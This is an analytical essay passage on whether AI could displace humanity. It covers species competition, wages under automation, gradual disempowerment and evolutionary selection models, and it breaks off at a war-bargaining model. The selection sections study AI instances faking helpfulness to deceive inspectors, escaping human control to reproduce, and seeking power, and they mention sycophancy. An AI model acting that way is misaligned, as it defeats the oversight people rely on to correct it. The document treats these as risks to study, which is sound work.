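Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that comparing AI with a rival species gets biology wrong. They wrote that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by changing the climate or habitat, and that none of these applied to AI. Because people supply AI with its energy, materials and chips, they reasoned, a superintelligent system would presumably want to preserve people. They therefore considered *mutualism*, in which both species benefit, far more likely than competition.

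The equations can also describe a case where each population lets the other grow larger, which makes the overlaps negative. With an overlap of −0.2 each way and the same carrying capacities as before, humans settle at 135 instead of 100, and AI at 177 instead of 150. AI could have this effect by improving crops or designing cheaper power stations.

Richards and colleagues made an exception for an economy in which everything from mining to chipmaking is automated. A superintelligent system might then decide that people were a drain on resources. They thought such an economy was unlikely for the foreseeable future, partly because robotics was developing much more slowly than AI. They also expected each major step towards it to give people a chance to intervene.

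One critic replied that people's role as suppliers protects them only for now, and that countries have economic and military reasons to give AI more control over infrastructure. This argument has become stronger since 2023 because robots have improved quickly.

Dependence also protects only as many people as the system needs. Richards and colleagues compare AI's need for humans with humans' need for oxygen-producing plants. But people still clear forests despite that need. If AI needed tens of millions of workers, as Cotra guesses it does today, it would have a reason to keep those workers alive, but that reason would not apply to the other 99% of humanity.

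Richards and colleagues also cite the Late Devonian to show that intelligence doesn't determine which species survives. The spread of plants in that period changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction that wiped out three-quarters of all species. This is a good objection to the claim that the more intelligent species always wins, but it also works against their own argument, because it shows that one form of life can destroy others just by growing, without intelligence, hostility or any contest. They answer that AI's effect on the climate is under human control because "data centers do not build themselves", which is true only as long as people do the building.

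### Where the comparison with species breaks down

The equations assume that each population grows until something stops it. Organisms do this because natural selection has favoured those that reproduce. A language model has no such history, and today the number of copies grows because people pay to run them. When a data centre takes water from a town, the centre's owners and customers benefit, so for now most of this competition is between groups of humans.

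Carrying capacity is also less fixed for people than for *Paramecium* in a tube. Humans have raised their own many times through farming, fertiliser and trade, and AI could help them do so again. In the example with an overlap of 0.5, raising the human carrying capacity from 100 to 150 would return the human population to 100. Whether AI's growth helps or harms people therefore depends partly on which carrying capacity rises faster, the human one or AI's.

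The comparison with species may understate how much AI systems would overlap with humans, though. Rival species often survive by specialising. Hardin quotes the ornithologist David Lack, who concluded that three kinds of ground finch on the same Galápagos island must differ in some way that keeps them from competing fully. Companies, however, have an incentive to build AI systems that do the same work as humans, because the most profitable jobs for an AI system are often ones that people already get paid to do.

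Unlike animals, people can also own resources. A farmer with title to a field can refuse to sell it to a solar company. Hardin notes that people restrain competition with cartels, patents and minimum wage laws, which implies that they can prevent competitive exclusion if they want to. But title protects the farmer only while courts enforce it, and most people don't own farmland. They have to buy their food, so competition for land could hurt them by raising food prices.

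## Competition through markets: wages, prices and ownership

Most people buy their food with money they earn by working. If AI systems could do all the same work for less, people would have to find work that someone would still pay them to do, or live on something other than wages. The economic principle of comparative advantage implies that people would still have something worth selling, but not that they would earn enough from it to live on.

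### Comparative advantage with two goods

A producer has a *comparative advantage* in making something if they give up less of other things to make it than another producer would. Suppose that in an hour an AI system with a robot can produce 20 designs or prepare 10 meals, and a person can produce one design or prepare five meals. The AI system is better at both. But it gives up two designs for every meal it prepares, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in meals.

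Both sides gain if they trade at a rate of one meal per design. In an hour, the person prepares five meals and trades two of them to the AI system's owner for two designs. The person then has three meals and two designs, which would have taken 2.6 hours to make alone. The AI system produces the two designs in six minutes, whereas preparing the two meals its owner receives would have taken it twelve minutes.

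Even if the AI system became a thousand times better at both tasks, the person would still have a comparative advantage in meals, because comparative advantage depends only on how productive each is at one task relative to the other.

### The ceiling on wages

The AI system also limits what the person can charge. It needs half an hour to prepare the five meals that take the person an hour. If the system costs $20 an hour to run, and anyone can rent one, nobody will pay a person more than $10 an hour to cook. If the running cost falls to $1, the most a person can earn falls to 50 cents an hour, even though the person's comparative advantage has not changed.

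Low pay would do little harm if the price of everything people buy fell as much as wages did. But the price of a meal might fall less, because producing it takes land and energy that AI owners may want for data centres and power stations. The table adds the cost of this land and energy to the cost of the AI system's time.

| AI system, per hour | Land and energy, per meal | Cost of three meals | Most a person can earn in eight hours |
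| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | $1 | $9.00 | $80 |
| $1 | $1 | $3.30 | $4 |
| $1 | $3 | $9.30 | $4 |

In the last row, the person still has a job and a comparative advantage, but a full day's pay buys less than half a day's food.

Something like this happened to working horses. The United States had roughly 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. Suppose a tractor did the work of ten horses for $20 a day. A horse's work would then be worth at most $2 a day, and a farmer would get rid of any horse that cost more than that to keep. The economics writer Noah Smith notes in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that horse feed became cheaper over time. The scarce resources were city land for stables and the time people spent looking after the animals, and both had more profitable uses once there were motor vehicles.

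*On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. It therefore treats the fact that people still keep horses for fun as a warning.

### The case for well-paid human work

Smith knows the horse example but still thinks people could have plentiful, well-paid jobs even if AI became better at everything. In his example, a unit of computing can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so the human keeps the job despite being a fifth as productive. The job could also pay well, because AI would make the customers rich. Smith suggests that people might readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor if average output per person reached $10 million a year.

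The doctor's job in this example depends on what the computing could earn elsewhere. Replacing the doctor takes a fifth of a unit, and that fifth could earn $400 in engineering, so the doctor keeps the job. If chips became so plentiful that the next best use of a whole unit earned only $100, replacing the doctor would cost $20, and the doctor could charge no more than that. Smith answers that more AI would also create more wealth, and therefore more demand for AI, so the value of computing would keep rising no matter how much of it there was.

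Smith's argument also requires a limit on AI that doesn't apply to people. Chips are such a limit, since human brains don't use them, and Smith expects chips to stay hard to make. By a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy isn't such a limit, because people need it too. If AI's owners could turn any amount of energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith points out that farming companies already use most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short.

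Smith expects most governments to step in before people starve. When he reissued his 2024 essay in 2026, he added that it argues for limiting how much land and energy data centres can take. That makes his position closer to his critics' than the essay's title suggests. *Why I'm worried about job loss* objects that people could keep a comparative advantage in only a handful of tasks, at a fraction of today's wages. Smith's argument rules this out only if his limits hold.

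### What the models predict

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo models an economy where computers can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. He finds that a worker's wage in this economy can't exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them.

He also explains why AI wouldn't leave some essential work to people, as it does in the simplest trade examples. Suppose AI made all the designs and people made all the food. The supply of designs would grow with the number of chips, but the supply of food would hardly grow, so food would become extremely expensive. AI's owners would then use some of their computing power to make food, and the cost of AI-made food would set the price of all food. People might keep work that the economy can grow without, such as hospitality and live performance, but their pay would also have to stay below the cost of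 replacing them.

In Restrepo's model, the value of computing settles at a constant level instead of rising forever, as it does in Smith's. Wages therefore stop growing while the economy continues to grow. Suppose it would take 100 units of computing to replace everyone's work. Workers get half of all income when the economy has 100 units and 1% when it has 9,900, though their wages are the same.

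Even so, Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before AI if computing and human skill were the only scarce inputs. A group of workers could always cut themselves off from AI and produce what they used to, so they would join the AI economy only if it paid at least as well. The argument fails if the workers also need land, because they would have to outbid AI's owners for it. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

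Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) is less optimistic about wages. It treats work as many small tasks, all of which the economy needs, and assumes that machines take over the simplest ones first. Wages stay high while there are too few people for the tasks only people can do. Once there are more than enough, the surplus workers must compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns for the same work.

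The outcome therefore depends on a race between automation and investment. If machines can do 90% of tasks, human labor stays scarce only if the economy has enough machines to do nine times as much work as all the people, and at 99%, enough to do 99 times as much. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
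| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks soon, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages collapse even though the economy ends up growing 18% a year. Workers do worse if a resource is in fixed supply. If a tenth of income goes to the owners of a resource such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Korinek and Suh also find that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. The dates follow from the assumed speed of automation, so they aren't forecasts.

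Much of Korinek and Suh's disagreement with Restrepo comes from what workers need besides their own skill. In Restrepo's model, workers can leave the AI economy and be as productive as before. Korinek and Suh model workers who depend on machines and would have to pay as much for them as an AI company would. Most real workers need equipment, buildings and land, so I expect Korinek and Suh's account to be the better guide to a fast transition.

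Matthew Barnett makes the most pessimistic forecast of wages in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Writing in January 2025, he guessed that there was about a one in three chance of this happening within 20 years, and two in three within 100. He uses a standard formula for the wage:

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour (including AI workers), K is equipment and buildings, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. If labour and equipment both grow a thousandfold and land stays the same, the wage is multiplied by 1,000^(−c). If c is 0.1, the wage halves unless technology doubles productivity.

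Barnett thinks advances in technology could easily keep wages from falling for many years, but not forever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AI workers pushes wages down.

In the past, wages could not stay below what workers needed to eat, because when workers starved, labour became scarce and pay recovered. AI workers would prevent this recovery by replacing the people who died, and wages could then fall to the cost of running an AI system. If energy were the only cost and an AI system could do an hour's work with 100 watt-hours, an hour's pay would buy less than a quarter of the 420 or so watt-hours of food energy a person needs to do the same work.

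### Wages and jobs in 2026

American workers already receive a record low share of what they produce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of nonfarm business output at 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. By a broader measure, pay and benefits were 49.6% of national income, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

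Most of this decline happened before AI could do much office work. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts labour's share at 63.9% in early 2000 and 53.7% in early 2026. *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) attributes the decline to automation in general, along with globalisation and weaker unions. The share then fell one percentage point in the next six months, about five times the average pace since 2000. That could be an early effect of AI, but quarterly figures are noisy and the bureau often revises them.

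If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, total hours worked should fall and output per hour should rise unusually fast. Output per hour in the third quarter was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, barely above the long-run average of 2.2%. During the quarter itself, it grew at an annual rate of 4.9% with no increase in hours, which is consistent with replacement, but one quarter is weak evidence. Hours had risen 0.2% in the year to the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and Crosby describes unemployment as relatively low. Workers mostly kept their jobs, but their hourly pay rose only 0.7% after inflation in the year to the third quarter, less than output per hour.

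AI might also reduce labour's share without replacing anyone, because the companies that sell chips and computing earn large profits with relatively few employees. These statistics can't separate that effect from the others. AI explains very little of the decline since 2000 and may explain some of the drop in 2026, but I wouldn't estimate how much.

### Owning the machines

Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them and vote to tax those machines, so a collapse in wages need not make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people vastly better off even as wages collapse, because people also have income from investments and other sources. They published this on the blog of their company, Mechanize, which is trying to automate work and so has an interest in the conclusion.

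If the economy grows enough, a tax on owners could more than replace the wages workers lose. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers get 53 of them. Output then grows twentyfold, which would take about 18 years at Korinek and Suh's 18% annual growth rate, while labour's share falls to 1%. Workers now earn 20 units, down from 53. But owners receive 1,980, and a 10% tax on that would raise 198 units, nearly four times the original wages.

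Without a tax, how people fare depends on what they own. If investments grow in line with the economy, someone with $10,000 invested would end up with $200,000, while people without investments would still have none. The richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of household-held shares, and most people in the world own no shares. Restrepo suggests either paying everyone a basic income or treating computing as a public resource and sharing its returns.

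All of this assumes that AI's income goes to people. Smith worries that AI systems might one day demand to own their means of production. That looks distant while AI agents still lose money running real businesses, but such ownership would remove the main reason to expect people to prosper without wages.

### Could people lose their influence anyway?

Investments and taxes protect people only while courts uphold ownership and governments pass the money on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this protection without any AI system trying to seize power. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Consumer spending is about 70% of American output, and consumers earn most of their money by working. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in armies and obey laws without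 constant force. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights.

A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Companies that profited from replacing people could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, making further replacement easier. Firms and governments that kept people in charge would fall behind those that didn't.

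Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. Under *relative disempowerment*, people may be rich but have less and less influence over the economy. Under *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford necessities in a booming economy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the economic part of the argument doesn't show that people as a whole would lose. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, competition between copies would probably push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People wouldn't need to keep up with the markets, since their AI systems could invest for them. According to the essay, a small group of people would probably end up with most of the power. It estimates that either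 this or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power to AI systems that do what their developers want.

One answer is that people may keep formal ownership but lose real control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it. This example supports Kulveit and colleagues less than it seems to, because British kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, and knew they were losing it. A better answer is that people without work would depend entirely on the state continuing to protect their dividends or basic income, whereas someone who loses their savings today can get a job.

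In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their influence declining are likely to organise against it, and Jedlička thinks some of the most serious disruptions may come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, as well as from AI itself. American voters' rejection of data centres is a small example of such resistance. But strikes become less effective as employers stop needing people's work.

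The critics make a good case that some people would keep power. But people who own almost nothing could lose their income whether AI systems or a few hundred shareholders ended up in charge. Their best chance of securing a share of AI's income, through ownership or taxes, is probably while employers and governments still need their work.

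## Selection among AI systems and what it favours

Competition between companies and governments also affects which AI systems exist. Developers copy and retrain the systems that do well and drop the rest. If this process is enough like natural selection, it could produce AI systems that behave as though they were fighting to survive, even if nobody designed them to. That would support the fifth premise, that AI systems want what humans need or use it up in pursuit of something else.

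### Selection without a wish to survive

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, some variants must leave more successors than others, and successors must resemble the individuals they came from. These conditions don't require DNA or a wish to survive.

Suppose two office assistants do equally good work and start with the same number of copies, but one is harder to remove because it has spread through its customers' files. Each year, customers drop 30% of the copies of the easy-to-remove assistant and 20% of the copies of the hard-to-remove one, and each remaining copy attracts the same number of new customers. After 20 years, the hard-to-remove assistant outnumbers the other by about 14 to 1. If developers base their next models on the more successful product, those models may be hard to remove too. Limited computing power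 intensifies the competition, because chips that run one system can't run another at the same time.

AI systems could also evolve much faster than people. Lo and Zhao count one cycle of training and deployment as an AI generation, which gives 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation.

Hintze points out that a model can't evolve by copying its own file exactly, because the copies don't vary. Selection also tends to lower mutation rates, since most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and a language model could lower its own rate to zero. In Hintze's experiments, very small language models reproduced with errors that their offspring inherited, and selection improved the models. For a large model, reproducing by teaching its offspring is still technically and economically infeasible. Most of the variation among today's models therefore comes from developers, who change the data and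 training methods with each release.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems. A system is selfish in this sense if it behaves in ways that spread systems like itself at the expense of others, whatever its intentions.

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, sets out the argument before criticising it. According to the argument, AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions. Selection typically produces selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when an animal helps its relatives or others who will return the favour. People aren't related to AI systems and would have little to offer systems that surpassed them at everything. Meanwhile, competition pushes companies and governments to hand more decisions to the most effective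 agents available. Hendrycks expects those agents to "tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

That last step is plausible because an agent willing to break a rule has every option an honest agent has, plus others. If one contract in fifty goes only to a bidder who lies, and nobody catches the liar, honest agents will slowly fall behind. But liars do get caught and lose customers, and ruthless agents didn't consistently do better even in the vending-machine simulations.

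Hendrycks's argument applies even if most developers are careful. If nine companies build considerate systems and one builds a ruthless system that spreads faster, the ruthless system will eventually be the most common. The dispute is over whether a ruthless system would spread faster.

### Dogs, cats and aeroplanes

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but so does dog breeding. Dogs vary, they inherit their parents' traits, and some have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed dogs that attacked them or stopped those dogs from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks conflates two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover any selection, including by breeders, but the tendency towards selfishness comes from *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses.

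On this view, domestication depends on who controls reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard them as only partly domesticated. AI systems are still thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which ones to train, release and withdraw. Human control over selection doesn't make AI safe, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army might want lethal machines.

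Boudry and Friederich also deny that fierce competition between companies amounts to blind selection. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. Nuclear power has become safer too. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses than a reactor and so can fail in more ways, and because engineers don't understand how it works inside. But breeders got roughly the animals they wanted without knowing anything about DNA, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

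An important difference from airlines is that a plane crash kills the airline's own customers, whereas an agent that deceives suppliers may please the customer it works for. Buyers' preferences therefore protect buyers much better than they protect other people, who have to rely on the law.

Unlike a dog, a model might also understand how people are selecting it and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. For selection to be the cause, each generation of models would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and correcting it. They know of no good reason to expect this. This is a good reply about where selfishness would come from, but if flawed training produced some selfish models by accident, developers would remove the obviously selfish ones and keep those that hid it well.

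Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger to human societies if they went "feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing with one another for computing time and money.

### Selected to please

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, concludes that nothing in the way AI systems are shaped and selected would produce a desire to dominate people or compete with them. Living things have to keep rebuilding their bodies or die, and natural selection has given them drives that make them do it. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, whereas an AI system whose power supply fails just stops. An AI system's preferences come from human writing and user feedback, and developers and customers select it for its usefulness.

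Heylighen sees nearly the opposite danger, sycophancy. A system selected to please may confirm whatever its user already believes. Heylighen attributes cases of paranoia, psychosis and suicide to chatbots that encouraged people's unhealthy lines of thought.

However, people can also select AI systems for traits that harm people, such as sycophancy. Developers presumably didn't intend to make systems sycophantic, but people rated agreeable answers highly and training made such answers more common. Darwin called the equivalent in farming "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed unintentionally by keeping the animals they like. Sycophancy is still very different from seeking power.

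Heylighen's argument also depends on people's approval continuing to decide which systems spread. An AI system that earned its own money and bought its own computing power would face selection much closer to the kind that shaped animals.

### Cowen asks for a model

In a 2023 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80% and asked why there was no formal model behind it. Such models are common in evolutionary biology and economics.

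Cowen wanted any model to include two things. First, people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least initially, and few people want ruthless assistants. Second, people can make contracts with AI systems that tie rewards to results, as employers do with staff. Such contracts might get the best possible work out of systems that don't mind risk. Systems that dislike risk will do too little, but probably still a fair amount, and people may stop investing in systems that do nothing at all.

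Lo and Zhao published a model in November 2026 that includes the first of these and a simple version of the second.

### Helpful and self-directed instances

Lo and Zhao treat an instance as a fixed amount of computing. In each generation, every instance is either *helpful* (they call it aligned) or *self-directed*. A helpful instance provides a service to people, which takes up a fraction c of the resources it could have used to produce more instances. A self-directed instance uses all its resources to produce more instances. Instances belong to lineages, and each lineage passes on a trait f, the share of its instances that are helpful.

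In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves m successors and a helpful one leaves m(1 − c). If every generation were normal and people never rewarded helpfulness, it would die out however small c was. Helpful instances would make people richer and better able to support AI, but this wouldn't preserve helpfulness, because people would support helpful and self-directed lineages equally.

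However, each generation has a probability p of a shock that hits every instance at once, such as a flaw in shared weights, a failure of the energy supply or a coordinated shutdown. After a shock, an instance leaves successors only if people restore it or its lineage recovers by itself. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. Each instance they restore leaves h_H successors. If a lineage can also recover by itself, this adds h_A successors for every instance, whether helpful or self-directed.

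| Average successors | Normal generation | Shock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful instance | m(1 − c) | s × h_H + h_A |
| Self-directed instance | m | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A |

For example, suppose that m is 1.5, helping carries a 10% penalty, and shocks occur in 2% of generations. Assume also that people direct their help perfectly, each restored instance leaves one successor, and a lineage can't recover by itself.

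| Helpful share | Normal generation | Shock | Long-run growth per generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | × 1.50 | × 0 | dies out |
| 10% | × 1.485 | × 0.1 | 40.7% |
| 20% | × 1.47 | × 0.2 | 41.3% |
| 50% | × 1.425 | × 0.5 | 39.5% |
| 100% | × 1.35 | × 1 | 34.2% |

The purely self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first shock, which comes after 50 generations on average and wipes it out. A lineage with 20% helpful instances loses four-fifths of its members in a shock but regains its former size within five normal generations. Helpful instances slow a lineage's growth in normal generations but allow it to survive shocks. Lineages with a suitable mixture therefore end up more numerous, even if no instance understands why or cares about people.

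### The share that selection favours

If people restore AI systems after shocks but give them no rewards in normal times, the favoured share of helpful instances is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

The formula applies when s is above one half. A result below 0 means that no helpfulness survives, and a result above 1 means that every instance is helpful. If people help both kinds of instance equally, selection favours no helpfulness.

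The first term, p/c, is the value of the insurance, which rises as shocks become more common and falls as helping takes more resources. The other two terms are subtracted from it. The second accounts for human help that goes to self-directed instances by mistake, and the third for the lineage's ability to recover by itself, which makes human help less valuable.

The first term comes from the simplest case, with perfect targeting and no self-recovery. The lineage's long-run growth rate is then

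p log(f × h_H) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − cf))

This is highest where p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which simplifies to f = p/c.

With p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and perfect targeting, the full formula becomes 0.20 − 0.98 × h_A/h_H.

| Self-recovery compared with human help | Favoured helpful share |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.20 |
| One tenth | about 0.10 |
| About a fifth or more | 0 |

In this example, selection would favour no helpfulness even if people still provided almost five times as much restoration as the lineage provided for itself.

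Human mistakes matter nearly as much. If the lineage can't recover by itself, the favoured share is 0.20 when people always direct their help correctly, about 0.15 when they do so 95% of the time, 0.08 at 90%, and zero below about 86%.

Rewards in normal times can change the result completely. If people give an instance extra resources worth a fraction B of its normal output, selection favours full helpfulness whenever (2s − 1)B is at least c. With perfect targeting, a 10% reward would be enough if c were 10%. Customers already do something like this when they pay for useful work, which supports Cowen and Heylighen for as long as people control the money. But customers pay for what helps them personally, while the helpful instances in the model benefit people in general.

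### How the need for people can fade

Lo and Zhao also let lineages invest in their own recovery. In the same example, with h_H equal to 1, each unit of resources that a lineage gives up to help people brings it 10 units of restoration after a shock. If a unit spent on private backups produced more than 10, selection would favour the backups and eliminate the help entirely. The switch is abrupt because both protect against the same shocks, so selection favours whichever provides more restoration per unit of resources. For this to happen, the lineage only has to be able to restore enough instances by itself, which doesn't require full physical self-sufficiency.

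AI systems' need for people can decline even if the technology does not improve. Suppose people can restore only a limited number of instances, and a lineage's self-recovery starts at 5% of the human help available per instance. Selection then favours a helpful share of about 0.15. If the AI population doubles, each instance gets half as much human help and the share falls to about 0.10. After another doubling, it is close to zero. This applies to help that is limited, such as technicians' time, but not to a software repair that fixes every copy at once.

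People might also stop choosing carefully which systems to help. Telling helpful systems from self-directed ones takes effort, and people who make no effort share in the benefits. In Lo and Zhao's version, careful and careless people pass on their habits to their descendants, and if everyone benefits equally, the careful ones gradually disappear. Human evolution is far too slow for that to be the main worry. But a company that pays for thorough testing while its rivals enjoy the benefits has an incentive every year to test less.

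### Enough help for people to survive

Selection could favour some helpfulness and still leave people worse off each generation. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows on its own, that helpful instances speed up its growth, and that self-directed instances slow it down. Both effects become stronger as the number of AI systems per person rises.

If there is no limit to how strong these effects can become, the helpful share that people need is

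required share = harm / (harm + benefit)

where harm is the effect of one self-directed instance and benefit the effect of one helpful instance. If the two are equal, at least half of all instances have to be helpful. Selection favours a share of 0.20 at most in the example without rewards, which would be enough only if a self-directed instance did less than a quarter as much harm as a helpful one did good. If the favoured share is too low, and AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population eventually falls to zero.

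When Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of illustrative values, assuming no self-recovery and no rewards, the favoured share was high enough in only 2.4% of them. Rewards worth 20% of normal output raised that to 36.4%. These figures suggest that restoring AI systems after failures would be a weak incentive by itself, but they depend on the ranges Lo and Zhao chose and aren't probabilities of survival.

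People have another protection if AI systems can't recover from shocks without them. A smaller human population can restore fewer instances, so each shock cuts the AI population more deeply. With fewer AI systems, people suffer less harm and can recover. In one simulation, the favoured share stayed at 0.20, below the 0.32 that people needed, and the human population fell, recovered, and then faced a growing AI population again. Butler hoped that machines would be kind to people because they needed them, but in this model that need protects people even when the systems aren't kind enough.

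The protection is weaker than it sounds. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population can't fall permanently to zero, but it could still become very small. They also assume that the help available to AI depends on the size of the human population, although a few thousand technicians might be enough to restore everything.

Chance can determine the result when AI systems can partly recover from shocks by themselves. In another set of simulations, shocks came in 10% of generations, helping carried a 20% penalty, people directed their help correctly 98% of the time, and they again needed a helpful share of 0.32. Under the formula, selection would reach that share only once human help was nearly six times as large as the lineage's self-recovery. The human population therefore had to grow large enough to provide that help before there were enough AI systems to make the population shrink.

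Lo and Zhao compare two runs with the same starting point, and people did better in the one where AI systems failed more often early on. In that run, five shocks in the first human generation held back the AI population, and people reached safety in the fourth generation. In the other, only one shock occurred, the AI population grew faster, and the human population declined towards zero. Across 1,000 runs, people reached safety within ten human generations, or roughly 250 to 300 years, in 52%. Lo and Zhao chose the starting values, so this figure isn't an estimate of humanity's chances.

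### Breeders who can be fooled

Lo and Zhao also test a scenario close to Boudry and Friederich's, in which people control which systems reproduce. People judge each instance and reduce the number of successors of any they judge to be self-directed. This test omits the shocks and rewards. People misjudge genuine behaviour 10% of the time, and helping uses 10% of an instance's resources. An instance can also use 15% to appear helpful to every inspector, or 20% to reproduce outside human control.

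The table gives the successors of each type, as a fraction of what a self-directed instance would leave without penalties.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Faking | Escaped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

A weak penalty makes open selfishness the best strategy. A very strong one favours faking helpfulness, because inspectors sometimes punish honest helpers by mistake and never catch the fakers. Genuine helpfulness does best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

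The best answer to the comparison with dogs is that how well people can domesticate AI depends on how hard it is to fool them. Breeders could make dogs tame because a vicious dog can't easily pass for a gentle one year after year. If faking carried a handicap of 20% instead of 15%, genuine helpfulness would still outcompete it, however harsh the penalties were. Better tests, which make faking harder, would therefore do more good than harsher penalties.

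Helpfulness that people have bred into AI systems can also disappear once people lose control of them. Suppose helping people leaves a system with 5% fewer successors in each generation, shocks are rare, and people then give the same help to every kind of system. Over 50 AI generations, or about one human generation, the ratio of fully helpful systems to self-directed ones would fall to about 8% of its starting value.

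### Assumptions behind the results

The insurance result depends on instances in the same lineage acting independently, so that some help people while others don't. But copies of one model may well behave alike. Lo and Zhao also work out the opposite extreme, in which all instances in a lineage do the same thing in each generation, so the lineage can't keep a mixture. In the example with 2% shocks and 10% costs, full helpfulness would then win only if self-recovery were below about 0.6% of human help. With independent instances, helpfulness survives up to about 20%.

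For selection to favour helping people, the shocks also have to be severe and reasonably common. Lo and Zhao know of no series of real events that could be used to estimate how often a shared failure would wipe out every instance that nobody restored. If such failures are very rare, p/c is tiny and selection barely favours helping people.

Another assumption of the model is that self-directed instances harm people. An instance could do that by using up land or energy that people need, as in competitive exclusion, but the model doesn't estimate how much harm this would cause. It also mostly leaves out the companies that build and sell AI, which could strengthen or destroy the incentive to help people.

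Timing may be the biggest gap between the model and the real world. Most of the results assume that AI systems already have the share of helpfulness that selection favours. In three simulated cases that began just after human control ended, a typical run took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to get close to that share. This equals 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years. A developer can change a model's behaviour in a single round of training, so developers' choices will probably matter much more than this gradual change for the next few decades. AI systems that took over their own training could change their behaviour just as quickly. Boudry and Friederich expect that such systems would plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. In that case, Hendrycks would be wrong about the cause of the danger, but people would be no safer.

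## Armed and digital conflict, and what humans could survive

AI systems that cared nothing for people and would probably win a war against them might still have good reason not to fight. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful way of dividing it would usually leave both better off. But they would have to agree on a division and keep to it.

### What a stronger side gains from peace

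Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out the standard model. Two sides dispute a prize worth 1, such as all the land in a region. The stronger side would win a war with probability p and take everything. War would cost the stronger side a and the weaker side b, measured as fractions of the prize. Fighting is therefore worth p − a to the stronger side and 1 − p − b to the weaker one. Both prefer peace if the stronger side's share lies between

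p − a and p + b.

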